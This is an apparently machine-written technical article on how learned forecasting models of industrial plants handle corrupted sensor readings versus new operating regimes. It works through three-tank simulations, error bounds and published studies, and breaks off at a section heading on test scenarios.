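# Perturbation robustness and generalisation to new operating regimes in learned models of industrial control systems

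## Learned plant models and the two ways of testing them

A learned model of an industrial plant is a function, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to the plant's sensor records instead of deriving it from physical equations. They use such models to forecast how a process will develop, detect faults and attacks, and choose control settings. A model that does well on ordinary records may still do badly when a sensor fails or when operators run the plant in a way the records do not cover. *Perturbation robustness* is how little a model's error grows when noise, a dead sensor or a similar fault corrupts familiar inputs. *Regime generalisation* is how accurate a model stays, without retraining, when operators run the same plant in an unfamiliar way. A model can have one of these properties without the other.

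### The plant and its controls

An industrial control system keeps a physical process, such as those in chemical works, power grids and water treatment plants, close to what its operators want. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes these systems as built from control loops. In each loop, a sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a set point, the level the operator has asked for, and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the command, which changes the process, and the sensor measures the result. Engineers call this a closed loop because the output feeds back into the input. An open loop runs on established settings without that correction. Real plants contain many loops, with cycle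 times from milliseconds to minutes, and some are nested so that a measurement in one loop determines the set point of another.

Research on learned models often uses the term "cyber-physical system" instead of "industrial control system". One definition in NIST's glossary entry *cyber physical systems* is a system that combines computation with physical processes, with both determining its behaviour. The term covers much more than factories. Another NIST entry, *cyber-physical systems CPS*, lists health care, emergency response and traffic management alongside manufacturing and energy. Industrial control systems and self-driving cars are both kinds of cyber-physical system.

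Forecasting is the task that researchers test most directly. The model predicts the next stretch of readings from a window of recent ones. In *Robustness and Generalization Performance of Deep Learning Models on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Windmann, Steude and Niggemann (2023) used 250 time steps from a simulated plant to predict the following 50. Such forecasts help engineers judge the condition of equipment and plan its maintenance.

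Intrusion detection uses similar inputs for a different task. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that most work on it uses a few public datasets, chiefly SWaT, WADI and HAI. These contain tank levels, flow rates, pressures, pump activity and valve positions, and the detector has to reproduce each sample's label, "normal" or "attack". Learned models can also be used in control. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026) concerns models that stand in for a chemical plant while an optimiser searches for better feed rates, recycle fractions and reactor temperatures. A wrong prediction can lead the optimiser to a setting that looks good only in the model.

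All three jobs involve state variables, which the plant produces (such as a water level), and control variables, which the operator or controller sets (such as a valve opening).

### Process phases, operating regimes and thin records

The simulation that Windmann and colleagues built in 2023 has three tanks in a row, with a valve between neighbouring tanks and a drain on the last. The plant fills Tank 1, mixes Tanks 1 and 2, mixes Tanks 2 and 3, refills Tank 1, repeats the two mixing steps and finally empties Tank 3. Each of these seven operations is a process phase lasting 50 time steps. During a phase, the control settings stay fixed and the water levels follow the physics. The settings then jump to new values and the next phase begins.

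An operating regime is a whole way of running the plant: the control settings, how they combine, and the order in which they come. (Some benchmarks say "operating mode".) Raising the inflow by half gives a new regime, and so does filling one tank while another empties. The pipes and the physics stay the same in both cases. For a single tank with an open drain, the physics fits on one line:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = q - k\sqrt{h}$$

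Here *h* is the water level, *q* the inflow and *k* a coefficient for how freely the valve lets water out. A change of regime alters *q* or *k*, or the times at which they change, but not the equation itself. A model that had learned this equation from the data could forecast any regime, provided it also had the new values of *q* and *k* or could infer them from recent readings. A model that had learned only the shape of the usual seven-phase cycle would forecast that cycle just as well, but there is no reason to expect it to do well in other regimes.

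Ordinary records cover so few regimes that it is hard to tell these two models apart. This is partly because experiments on a running plant can be expensive and dangerous. *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (2025) describes an industrial compressor on which the rest of the plant depends. Interruptions are expensive, and large experimental changes to the settings risk reversing the flow through the machine, so engineers can run only short tests near the current operating point. For other data, they rely on the plant historian, a database that archives measurements, set points and controller outputs over long periods. Even years of this data can contain very little variety because, as Kampourakis and colleagues point out, normal industrial operation is often repetitive.

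The records also make it hard to tell which control caused a change. *Systematic Generalization in Neural Networks-based Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models* (Bansal, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) notes that operators may use only a few pre-defined combinations of control settings, although the controls are physically independent. Suppose operators always open a certain valve when they start a certain pump. The data then cannot separate the valve's effect on the tank level from the pump's. A model can attribute the change to the wrong one and predict just as accurately until somebody starts the pump with the valve shut.

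*Hydraulic Parameter Estimation for District Heating Based on Laboratory Experiments* (2024) compares a model trained on realistic data, whose valve set points stay within limited intervals, with one trained on data that deliberately cover a wider range. The first model had fairly small errors within those intervals but could not extrapolate beyond them. The realistic data represented only two weeks of operation. A longer record might have improved the model, but only if the extra weeks had included valve set points outside those intervals.

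Simulated experiments usually offer easier conditions than this. For the chemical plant in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, the training data came from random steps of up to 30% in the feed rates and recycle fractions and up to 10% in the temperature. According to the paper, these steps are more aggressive than industry typically permits, so the data are probably richer than a practitioner could get.

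### Corrupted readings and new regimes

Suppose a tank holds 40 cm of water with its drain shut, and the inflow raises the level by 1 cm per time step. After ten steps the level will be 50 cm.

In a perturbation test, the experimenter corrupts the reading. For example, the gauge might show zero for a few steps while the water keeps rising as before. The correct forecast is still 50 cm, and a robust model predicts a value close to that.

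In a regime test, the gauge reads correctly but the plant behaves in a way that the training data did not cover. The operator raises the inflow by half, so the level rises 1.5 cm per step and the correct forecast is now 55 cm. A model fails the test if it still predicts 50 cm because the tanks in its training data always filled at the old rate.

So the same steadiness can count as success in one test and failure in the other, even though the inputs may look alike. Suppose a gauge shows 60 cm where the usual cycle would give 40 cm. The gauge could be reading 50% too high, in which case the forecast should start from 40 cm, or it could be right, and the forecast should start from 60 cm. It is impossible to tell which from that reading alone, but other sensors and the tank's recent history sometimes provide enough evidence.

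Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness*, offer the most complete catalogue of perturbations for plant data. They apply ten:

- a constant offset on the signal, which they call drift
- a signal whose amplitude shrinks
- random noise
- a sensor stuck at one value
- a missing segment of data
- sampling that temporarily runs too fast
- sampling that temporarily runs too slow
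- a single extreme spike
- an on/off or multi-position device reported in an invalid state
- such a device flickering between two valid states

Each perturbation affects a tenth of the sensors, and its severity increases from zero to the largest realistic level. The experimenters normally leave the data in the forecast period unchanged, because the model is not meant to predict what a broken sensor will show. When data are missing, however, the forecast starts from the latest remaining readings, so the forecast period also shifts.

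Much of the literature uses the term "out of distribution" (OOD) for both tests, since it means only that the test data come from a different probability distribution than the training data. *VLBM* (2026), a paper on forecasting, lists both regime changes and sensor drift as sources of such shifts, but Bansal and colleagues use "OOD" only for unseen combinations of control settings. A claim that a model is "robust to OOD data" could therefore refer to a noisy gauge or to a plant running in a way it has never run before. The word "generalisation" is similarly ambiguous. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a systematic review of models for equipment health, found that authors seldom separate held-out data from familiar conditions and data from novel ones, and that most of the reported evidence concerns familiar conditions.

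### From noise to a new phase

The table lists the cases that experimenters use, roughly in order from simple sensor problems to behaviour that the plant has never shown. The sampling case comes from the 2025 catalogue, and the others follow the 2023 three-tank study.

| Case | What happens | Are the readings correct? | The right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random errors on the sensors grow | No | Unchanged, or nearly so |
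| Dead sensor | One gauge shows zero for up to 50 steps | No | Unchanged |
| Altered sampling | The recording runs too fast or too slow for a while | Values yes, timing no | Unchanged |
| Altered phase length | Filling or mixing takes more or less than 50 steps | Yes | Familiar levels at different times |
| Scaled flows | Inflows and valve coefficients rise by 50% | Yes | Generally higher levels, same sequence |
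| Recombined phases | Tank 1 fills while Tank 3 empties | Yes | Familiar movements in a new combination |
| New phase | Both connecting valves open and all three tanks mix | Yes | Movements absent from the records |

The top and bottom rows of the table are easy to classify, but the middle rows are not. Windmann and colleagues counted altered phase length as a perturbation in 2023. On the strict definition it is a small change of regime, because the sensors are not at fault, the tank really did fill for longer, and the correct output changed as a result. But the timing of pumps and operators always varies a little, so an engineer could reasonably treat a shift of a few steps either way as a perturbation that a model should tolerate. Altered sampling produces a similar stretched curve, but only the recording has changed.

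The 2023 study treats a 50% increase in flows as a test of generalisation, which seems right, but a 2% increase would be lost in normal daily variation, and there is no natural threshold between the two. Where a study draws the line can affect which models are called "robust" and which "general", so it is safer to look at the individual test cases than at the category they are listed under.

The bottom two rows require a model to have learned different things. Filling Tank 1 and emptying Tank 3 do not directly affect each other, so a forecaster could get the combination right by taking the curve for Tank 1 from one familiar phase and the curve for Tank 3 from another. This no longer works when both connecting valves are open, because Tank 2 gains water from one neighbour while losing it to the other, and its level affects the flow through both valves, so the result is not the sum of two known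 curves.

Merging phases also shortens the cycle from seven phases to six, which could cause prediction errors unrelated to the new combination. The 2023 study therefore includes a variant that keeps the cycle at seven phases by adding one in which the levels stay constant.

### The models that recur

A handful of model families appear in nearly all of these experiments.

A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) stacks several layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function between them. It takes in the whole window of readings at once, and nothing in its structure reflects their order in time.

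*Recurrent networks* process the readings one step at a time and carry a summary, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates that regulate what enters and leaves this summary, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler version with fewer gates.

A *temporal convolutional network* (TCN) slides small filters along the series. The filters use only past values, spaced further apart in each successive layer so that the network can cover a long history.

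For each time step in a window, a *Transformer* computes how much weight to give to each of the other steps. The memory and computing time this takes grow with the square of the window's length. In 2023, a window of 250 steps limited the size of the Transformers that Windmann and colleagues could train.

### Measuring the error

The usual yardstick is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between forecast and truth:

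$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose the true levels over three steps are 40, 42 and 44 cm and the model forecasts 41, 42 and 41. The errors are 1, 0 and −3, their squares are 1, 0 and 9, and the MSE is 10/3, or about 3.3. The 3 cm error contributes nine-tenths of the total. Squaring deliberately gives large errors more weight, so a model with rare but large failures can score worse than one that is always slightly off.

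A model's *clean error* is its error on unperturbed test data held out from training. Experimenters usually get such data by cutting the record into separate stretches of time. In 2025, Windmann and colleagues used 70% for training, 15% for choosing between versions of a model and 15% for the final test, with small gaps between the stretches to stop information leaking across. This is a sound check against memorisation, but if the plant ran the same way throughout, with working sensors, a low clean error is little evidence of how well the model would handle a dead gauge or a new regime.

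Both tests use that MSE as the baseline. In the perturbation test, if a sensor fails and the same model now forecasts 44, 45 and 49 cm for the same three steps, the errors are 4, 3 and 5 cm and the MSE is 50/3, five times the baseline. In the regime test, the true levels change as well. If the tank fills faster and reaches 43, 46 and 49 cm while the model forecasts 41, 42 and 45 cm, the MSE is 12.

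The factor of five is relative to the model's clean error, so a model with a poor clean error can look robust because it had little accuracy to lose. The 12 is an MSE, which depends on the units. An MSE of 1 square centimetre would be good for a forecast of the level in a deep tank but bad for one in a shallow tray. The 2025 study rescales every sensor by its mean and spread in the training data, so errors on different sensors can be compared. On that scale, always predicting the training average would give an MSE of about 1 on data resembling the training set.

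## Theory: why passing one test does not imply passing the other

Both tests score a model by its average error, but they use different inputs and count different answers as correct. Let *x* stand for everything the model receives, that is, the recent readings and the control settings. The *plant function* *F* gives the correct output *y* for any *x*, and *f* is the learned model. The training data are pairs (*x*, *y*) from a distribution *P*. If ℓ is a loss such as the squared error, the *perturbation risk* is

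$$R_{\text{pert}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P,\;\delta}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),\,y)\big]$$

where δ is the corruption. The *regime risk* is

$$R_{\text{regime}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),\,F(x))\big]$$

where *Q* is a distribution that lies outside the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define "extrapolation error" in almost the same way.

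*F* has to be the same function in training and in the new regime, which requires *x* to contain everything that affects the outcome. Suppose a plant has a hand-operated drain that nobody logs. The level can then rise on one day and stay steady on another after the same readings and recorded settings, so no function of *x* is right on both days. A model's failure there comes from missing information, not from having learned the wrong function.

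### Different models with the same clean error

A model that always returns the same number has *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every δ. Its perturbation risk equals its clean error, so it is perfectly robust by definition, but it is useless for prediction. For a tank whose level cycles steadily between 0 and 50 units, the best constant forecast is 25, which has an MSE of about 208 whether or not the gauge is noisy.

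The constant model's poor clean error shows that it is wrong, but a wrong model can also have a perfect clean error. Suppose that, of the pump and valve that operators always use together, the pump adds 2 units of water per step and the valve lets out 1. The level then rises by 1 whenever both are on. A linear model with the correct weights, +2 for the pump and −1 for the valve, fits these records exactly, but so does any other linear model whose two weights add up to 1, such as +1 for the pump and 0 for the valve. If somebody starts the pump with the valve shut, the level rises by 2, as the correct model forecasts, but the +1/0 model forecasts a rise of 1.

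Nonlinear models have the same problem. If we add to *f* a function that is zero on all the training inputs and nonzero elsewhere, the clean error does not change, but the regime risk can become arbitrarily large.

### How far smoothness reaches

To guarantee anything about a new input, one has to limit how fast the functions can change. Suppose *f* changes by at most *L_f* units of output per unit of input, and *F* by at most *L_F*. (Mathematicians call these Lipschitz constants.) Take a new input *x′*, let *x* be the nearest training input and let *d* be the distance between them. By the triangle inequality,

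$$|f(x')-F(x')|\le|f(x')-f(x)|+|f(x)-F(x)|+|F(x)-F(x')|$$

The model can change by at most *L_f·d* over that distance and the plant by at most *L_F·d*, so

$$|f(x')-F(x')|\le|f(x)-F(x)|+(L_f+L_F)\,d$$

If both limits equal 1, a noise-sized *d* of 0.1 adds at most 0.2 to the error at the training point. A regime-sized *d* of 5 can add as much as 10, so the bound guarantees very little if the output only ranges over about 10 units.

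*Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (2024) gives a related bound on the error outside a cube of training inputs, which depends on the distance from the cube and the smoothness of both the target and the network. The result guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it.

For a true perturbation, the bound is tighter. The correct answer is still *F*(*x*), so the plant's own term drops out and noise of size 0.1 adds at most 0.1 to the error. Training a model with a small *L_f* reduces this further. In a new regime, that helps only up to a point, because training cannot change the plant's *L_F*, and too small an *L_f* guarantees failure if the plant's output changes substantially. Suppose the plant's output changes by 5 over a distance of 5, and the model's *L_f* is 0.2. The model's output can then change by at most 1, so its error is at least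 4 minus its error at the training point.

The bound covers the worst case, and a model's actual error can be far smaller. If *f* and *F* are the same function, the error is zero at any distance. Some perturbations are also large. A gauge that drops from 40 to zero moves the input by 40, and smoothness guarantees little there either.

### One tank and three models

In a simple example, a tank repeatedly fills by 1 unit per step for 50 steps, then drains by 1 unit per step for 50 steps. Model A matches the last 100 readings to the usual cycle to find the tank's current position in it, then forecasts the level from that position. It does not use the valve settings. Model B adds the net flow that the operators have commanded for the forecast period to the last reading. Both models' forecasts are exact when the readings are clean and the tank follows its usual cycle.

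With independent noise of variance 9 added to every reading, the gauge is typically off by about 3 units. B passes on the error in its single reading, so its MSE is 9. A uses 100 readings to estimate only its place in the cycle. The level changes by 1 unit per step, so misplacing the cycle by one step puts the level off by one unit. The variance of a least-squares estimate is the noise variance divided by the sum of the squared slopes, here 9/100, so A's MSE is about 0.09.

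Next, the operators open the drain when the filling tank reaches level 25, so that outflow matches inflow and the level stays at 25. Both models then forecast what the level will be 25 steps later. A forecasts 50, because the tank has always been full by then. Its error is 25, which gives a squared error of 625, ignoring its small error in finding its place. B adds a net flow of zero to its last reading, so its MSE is still 9.

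A is a hundred times better than B in the noise test but about seventy times worse in the new regime. The two properties are compatible, though, since a third model, C, does well on both tests. C takes each of the last 100 readings, adds the net flow commanded since that reading, and averages the results. Each adjusted reading is an independent estimate of the current level with variance 9, so the average has variance 0.09. C then adds the commanded flow for the forecast period, as B does.

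| Model | Clean gauge, usual cycle | Noisy gauge, usual cycle | Noisy gauge, drain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: place in the cycle | 0 | 0.09 | about 625 |
| B: last reading plus flow | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| C: average plus flow | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Shifting the readings moves either forecast by at most about a tenth of the total shift, so A and C are equally smooth in their readings. They differ because C uses the right relation between flow and level, while A does not.

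C's weakness is that it relies on this relation completely. Suppose the tank has a leak of 0.1 units per step that is missing from the commanded flow. The 100 readings are on average 49.5 steps old, so C overestimates the current level by about 5 units, and its MSE rises to nearly 25. Engineers usually deal with this by correcting a running estimate:

$$\hat h_t = p_t + K\,(r_t - p_t), \qquad p_t=\hat h_{t-1}+u_t$$

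Here *u* is the commanded net flow, *p* the level that the balance equation predicts, *r* the new reading and *K* a number between 0 and 1. With *K* = 0.1, the leak causes a steady error of 0.9 units and the noise contributes a variance of about 0.47, so the MSE is about 1.3. A larger *K* corrects for the leak faster but lets in more noise. This trade-off comes from uncertainty about the balance equation, and it does not cause a model that handles noise well to perform badly in new regimes.

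In *Neural-ESO*, Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026) built a learned counterpart for drones, which meet disturbed air near the ground when they land. A neural network predicts the disturbing force, and a conventional observer (a filter built on the equations of motion) estimates the network's error from the difference between predicted and measured positions. They limit the network's Lipschitz constant and prove that the errors of the whole system enter a bounded region and stay there, provided that the disturbance and the control input do not change too fast. This does not guarantee that the errors are small. They report more reliable operation than competing methods, both in normal landings and in conditions outside the training data, such as a slope beside the landing zone. Their method also retrains the network on data collected in the new conditions, and any improvement from that step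 is adaptation, not regime generalisation as defined here.

### What networks do beyond their data

C's designer knew the balance equation, but a network has only its training data and the biases of its structure and training procedure. It therefore matters how networks tend to behave outside the range of their training data.

Xu and colleagues study how multilayer perceptrons with ReLU units behave outside their training range. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network's output is a piecewise linear function of its input. They prove that, along any straight line outward from the origin, the predictions of a trained two-layer network approach a straight line. At distance *t*, the slope is within a constant times 1/*t* of its final value. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitesimally small steps, a setting known as the neural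 tangent kernel regime. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an *R*² always above 0.99.

A network like this cannot follow a curve far beyond its training data. The networks that Xu and colleagues trained failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The square root matters here because it determines the outflow in the one-tank equation. Suppose the training data cover levels up to 100 cm and the network continues beyond that in a straight line with the slope it had at 100 cm. At 150 cm it puts the square root at 12.5 instead of 12.25, an error of 2%. At 400 cm it gives 25 instead of 20, an error of 25%. A large change of regime could therefore do visible harm where a moderate one might not.

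A ReLU network can extrapolate correctly when the target function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that it converges to the target everywhere if there is enough training data and the data extends in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, or kept some inputs to one sign, the networks extrapolated much worse. A valve that never moves is a constant input. A pump and valve that always move together also break the condition, because the data lacks some combinations of the two. Ordinary linear regression only needs the inputs to vary independently. The requirement is stricter for a ReLU network because its slope can change between regions, unlike a linear model's.

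People often overstate these theorems, according to *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026). The proofs cover ReLU units, and extending them to the smoother units common in practice takes separate work. When Rocha and colleagues measured a network of GELU units, one of these smoother types, its output grew on both sides of the data, although the shape of a single unit suggests that it should grow without limit on one side and level off on the other.

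They also show that good accuracy within the range of the training data reveals little about the function the network has learned. They fitted *x*² with networks of twelve ReLU units, using between 5 and 150 training points. With more points, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of creases in use only rose from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly put the creases in better places. The result was still a chain of straight segments, and nothing in the training data makes it keep curving after the last point.

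Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread for each input, changes how the network extrapolates. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves, again for infinitely wide networks, that a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded however extreme the input is. Without one, the output grows without limit for some training sets. In the paper's experiments on sine, linear and quadratic targets, plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

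If a faulty gauge reports ten times the true flow, levelling off limits the error in the forecast. But if the flow really has risen and the plant responds in proportion, the plain network's straight line is the better forecast. A safeguard against corrupted inputs can therefore make a model worse in a new regime, depending on the plant.

Some networks drift towards the constant model. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards the best guess possible without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average training output. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant bias terms dominated the output. There were exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network,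 and none of the datasets came from an industrial plant. If models that forecast plant behaviour drift in the same way, their forecasts in a new regime will look steady and plausible, and an operator may find the errors harder to notice than extreme values.

### Proofs about unobserved regimes

In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) study the problem in models that should reproduce a dynamical system's long-run behaviour as well as its next few steps. They consider systems that can settle into more than one long-run behaviour, like a ball that can come to rest in either of two valleys. The starting states that lead to the same outcome form a *basin of attraction*. The model trains on data from some basins and has to predict behaviour in the others.

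A new basin differs slightly from a new operating regime, because the control settings stay fixed and only the starting state changes. The logical problem is still the same, since one equation governs both regions and the data cover only one of them.

They judge a model by whether its long-run behaviour is right, because in a chaotic system even a perfect model soon has a large MSE if the starting state is slightly off. They call a problem *strictly learnable* if every model with zero error on the observed basins also has zero error on the unobserved ones. Whether this holds depends on which models are allowed.

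One trajectory can be enough to determine the equation if the modeller supplies a list of candidate terms, such as *x*, *x*² and *xy*, and an algorithm selects and weights a few of them. The trajectory must not be one that several equations in the listed terms could produce, and the list must contain the right terms. For the tank in the previous section, it would need the square root of the level. When Göring and colleagues omitted the cubic term for the Duffing system, a standard oscillator with two resting points, the fitted equation was right only near the data.

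If every smooth equation is allowed, the problem is not strictly learnable. Göring and colleagues prove that infinitely many equations have zero error on the observed basins but an error of at least some fixed ε on the unobserved ones. The proof requires a system with several basins and a technical condition on how trajectories mix in the unobserved region, but it does not depend on the training loss.

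The theorem does not show whether training ends up at one of these bad equations, so the paper also reports experiments. Three kinds of model (a neural differential equation, a reservoir computer and a recurrent network) were each trained 50 separate times on four trajectories from one basin of the Duffing system. All three kinds reproduced the training basin but failed to generalise to the other. The same designs could learn both basins when trained on data from both, so they did not lack capacity.

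Another experiment started with 20 recurrent networks that already handled both basins and retrained each one 20 times on data from a single basin. Error on the basin left out rose about twentyfold, while error on the other stayed much the same, so testing only on the familiar data would not have revealed the problem. Engineers who keep updating a good model with routine records could cause the same problem, though this experiment used a simple simulated oscillator.

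### Replies to the pessimistic result

In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) reached a much more hopeful result for one of the same kinds of model, the reservoir computer. This is a recurrent network with fixed random connections in which only the output weights are trained, by linear regression. They trained one with 75 nodes on ten trajectories from a single basin of the Duffing system. It found the resting point in the other basin and usually predicted correctly which starting states led there.

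The range of the training data mattered more than the amount. When starting states came from a wide area, models trained on one basin did about as well as models trained on both. When Norton and colleagues narrowed the area to within 4 units of the centre, the model missed the unseen resting point at 3.16 and predicted a false one near 1.11. Adding more trajectories from a narrow area did not fix this. The useful information was in the movements far from rest, before the system settled. If industrial plants behave like this system, a model could learn more from a week of start-ups and disturbances than from a year of steady running.

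On a harder system, a pendulum swinging over three magnets, a larger reservoir trained on one basin predicted the correct magnet 67% of the time, compared with 47% for guessing the nearest magnet.

The theorem by Göring and colleagues describes which models fit the data, not which one a given training method picks, so these results do not contradict it. They do conflict with the group's experimental finding that generalisation fails however much data one basin supplies. The two groups used different training trajectories and reservoir setups, which probably explains much of the conflict, but neither paper resolves it. Norton and colleagues agree that data from one region cannot determine the rest without some built-in preference, and suggest that regression with small output weights may supply one by favouring simple solutions.

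Their reservoirs were often right about basins they had no data from, although they had no exact equation for the process behind the data. This also counts against the strongest claim in Rocha and colleagues' *Exactness at Inference*, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to that process. The claim may be true of exact answers at any distance from the training distribution, but being often right would be good enough for many practical purposes.

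Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), from the same group as the 2024 paper, come closer to the question of operating regimes because they vary a control parameter. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, they study what stops models from extrapolating past a tipping point, where a small change in a setting alters the kind of behaviour, for example from steady to oscillating. Their models learn many related systems at once, with shared weights and one or a few extra numbers, called latent features, for each system. These features often track the real control setting.

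Changing a latent feature usually alters nearly all the network's weights, while a real control tends to affect only one or two mechanisms. The training data do not rule out the extra effects, which grow as the setting moves away from the training range. Trede and colleagues added a penalty that pushes most of the effects to zero and trained on the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, in its steady range. Models with and without the penalty had about the same clean error there, so an engineer could not have used it to choose between them. Beyond the transition to chaos, the unpenalised models failed, while the penalised ones stayed close to the true behaviour.

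Another problem is that a single feature links where a system settles to how quickly it returns there after a disturbance, although the two are often physically separate. In the one-tank equation, for example, doubling the inflow quadruples the level at which the tank settles and halves the rate of return. Trede and colleagues gave each property its own feature. Their model then predicted both the start and the later end of oscillations in the Selkov oscillator, a simple chemical model, from training data that contained neither.

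For models that advance in fixed time steps, they also derive a limit on how far one can extrapolate before an unavoidable error exceeds a chosen tolerance. The error grows with the square of both the control parameter and the step length. All these remedies assume that the setting enters the equations in a simple form, and the sparsity penalty also assumes that the setting affects few mechanisms. The one-tank equation meets both conditions, but a large plant might not.

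### Training on noisy data

Adding noise to the training inputs is the most common way to make a model robust, and for a linear model its effect is easy to derive. Let *w* be the weights and let every input receive independent noise of variance σ². The cross term averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(w\cdot(x+\delta)-y)^2\big]=(w\cdot x-y)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

Noise training is therefore the same as ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The penalty lowers *L_f*, which helps against perturbations but could either help or harm in a new regime.

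In the pump and valve example, with noise on both recorded signals, training would find weights of roughly one half each, because the penalty favours these among all weights that add up to 1. The true weights are +2 and −1, so with the pump on and the valve shut, the level rises by 2 but the model forecasts about 0.5. If the two devices had instead been identical pumps that each added half a unit, the training data would have been the same, but the noise-trained model would have been almost exactly right about either pump running alone.

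For the tank, noise training would penalise model B but could not distinguish A from C, since both have an MSE of 0.09 on the usual cycle. It might even favour a model that ignores the gauge and counts the steps since the valves last switched. Gauge noise does not affect that model, but if the operators start filling with 10 units still in the tank, its predictions will be wrong by 10 until they stop.

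The experiments are also inconclusive. Norton and colleagues added noise to their training inputs to keep long forecasts stable, and their models still generalised to unseen basins. So models trained with noise can generalise to new regimes, but this does not show that the noise caused the generalisation.

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) tests an alternative to training on particular sensor faults, since no developer can anticipate every kind. In simulated driving, an agent uses a learned model of its surroundings to predict each new observation, then measures how far the actual observation differs. When the difference is unusually large, the agent ignores the sensors responsible or relies on the prediction instead. With several sensors failing under Gaussian noise, it did about as well as an agent trained on that noise.

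Their tests corrupted the sensors with noise, glare, blockages and delays, and in the multi-sensor tests at least one sensor always worked. In a new regime, the sensors work but the model's prediction is wrong, which also produces a large gap between the prediction and the readings. With the drain open, a rule like this built on model A could discard the correct readings of 25 and keep the wrong forecast of 50.

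## A simulated three-tank plant put through both tests

Windmann and colleagues trained seven forecasters on one operating regime of a simulated three-tank plant, then measured each trained model's error under three perturbations and in four new regimes. They presented the results at a time-series workshop at IJCAI 2023, an AI conference. Several models did well on one test and badly on the other, although some of these contrasts have more to do with the plant's timetable than with its physics.

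### The equations

The levels in the three tanks follow these equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot h_1 &= q_1 - k_{12}\,s(h_1-h_2)\\
\dot h_2 &= k_{12}\,s(h_1-h_2) - k_{23}\,s(h_2-h_3)\\
\dot h_3 &= q_3 + k_{23}\,s(h_2-h_3) - k_3\sqrt{h_3}
\end{aligned}$$

A dot means a rate of change. The levels are *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, and the inflows are *q*₁ and *q*₃. The valves between neighbouring tanks have coefficients *k*₁₂ and *k*₂₃, and the drain has coefficient *k*₃. The function *s*(*d*) is the square root of the absolute value of *d*, with the sign of *d*, so water always runs from the higher level to the lower.

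The square root comes from Torricelli's law for flow through an opening. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) applies the same law to a similar plant, where the flow through each drain is also proportional to the valve's opening.

For some phases, the equations have a simple solution. Suppose only the valve between Tanks 1 and 2 is open and the levels differ by *d*. One tank loses what the other gains, so the gap shrinks at a rate of 2*k*₁₂√*d*, and its square root falls by the same amount in every step until the levels meet:

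$$\sqrt{d(t)}=\sqrt{d(0)}-k_{12}\,t$$

With a starting gap of 36 units and a coefficient of 0.1, the square root of the gap falls from 6 to 1 over a 50-step phase, which leaves a gap of 1 unit.

Every term in the equations contains exactly one control setting, as a multiplier, so the settings' effects on the rates of change add up. Suppose the levels are 49, 40 and 4 and both connecting valves have a coefficient of 0.1. Tank 2 gains 0.3 per step from Tank 1 and loses 0.6 to Tank 3, so its level falls by 0.3, the sum of the two valves' separate effects. The effects add up only at a given set of levels, not over whole 50-step curves, so a model would have to learn the rates to handle every combination of settings.

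A learning method can find these rates if it is given the right candidate terms. In an earlier study of a nearly identical plant, *Learning Physical Concepts in CPS*, Steude, Windmann and Niggemann (2021) gave an equation-finding algorithm 50 simulated steps from each of 1,000 random starting states. The algorithm recovered the equations easily when its list of candidate terms included the signed square root, but found no simple equation without it. The seven forecasters of 2023 were not given a list of candidate terms.

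### Training and the seven models

The plant repeats a 350-step cycle of seven 50-step phases. To make the simulation more realistic, Windmann and colleagues added random noise to the sensors and a slow wave to the inflow, which imitates a plant ramping up and shutting down. The training set contained 1,000 windows starting at random points in the record, each with 250 steps of input and 50 to forecast. The validation and test sets contained 100 windows each.

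Because the windows start at random points, nearly every forecast runs past the end of a phase. On average, about half of the 50 steps come after the controls have switched. A good forecast therefore requires predicting what the plant will do next as well as how water flows.

The team tested a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and two versions each of three other designs:

- The GRU forecasts all 50 steps at once from its final hidden state. The GRU-AR forecasts one step, feeds the result back in and repeats.
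- The TCN is the ordinary convolutional network. The TCN-FAE squeezes the window into a short code, and training requires it to reconstruct the input from that code as well as forecast.
- The Transformer is the standard design. The Transformer-CE first passes the series through convolutions that use only past values.

For each design, the team searched over many settings, such as the number and size of the layers, and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The clean errors of the chosen versions ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38, so they would have given an engineer little basis for choosing between the designs.

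### The seven scenarios

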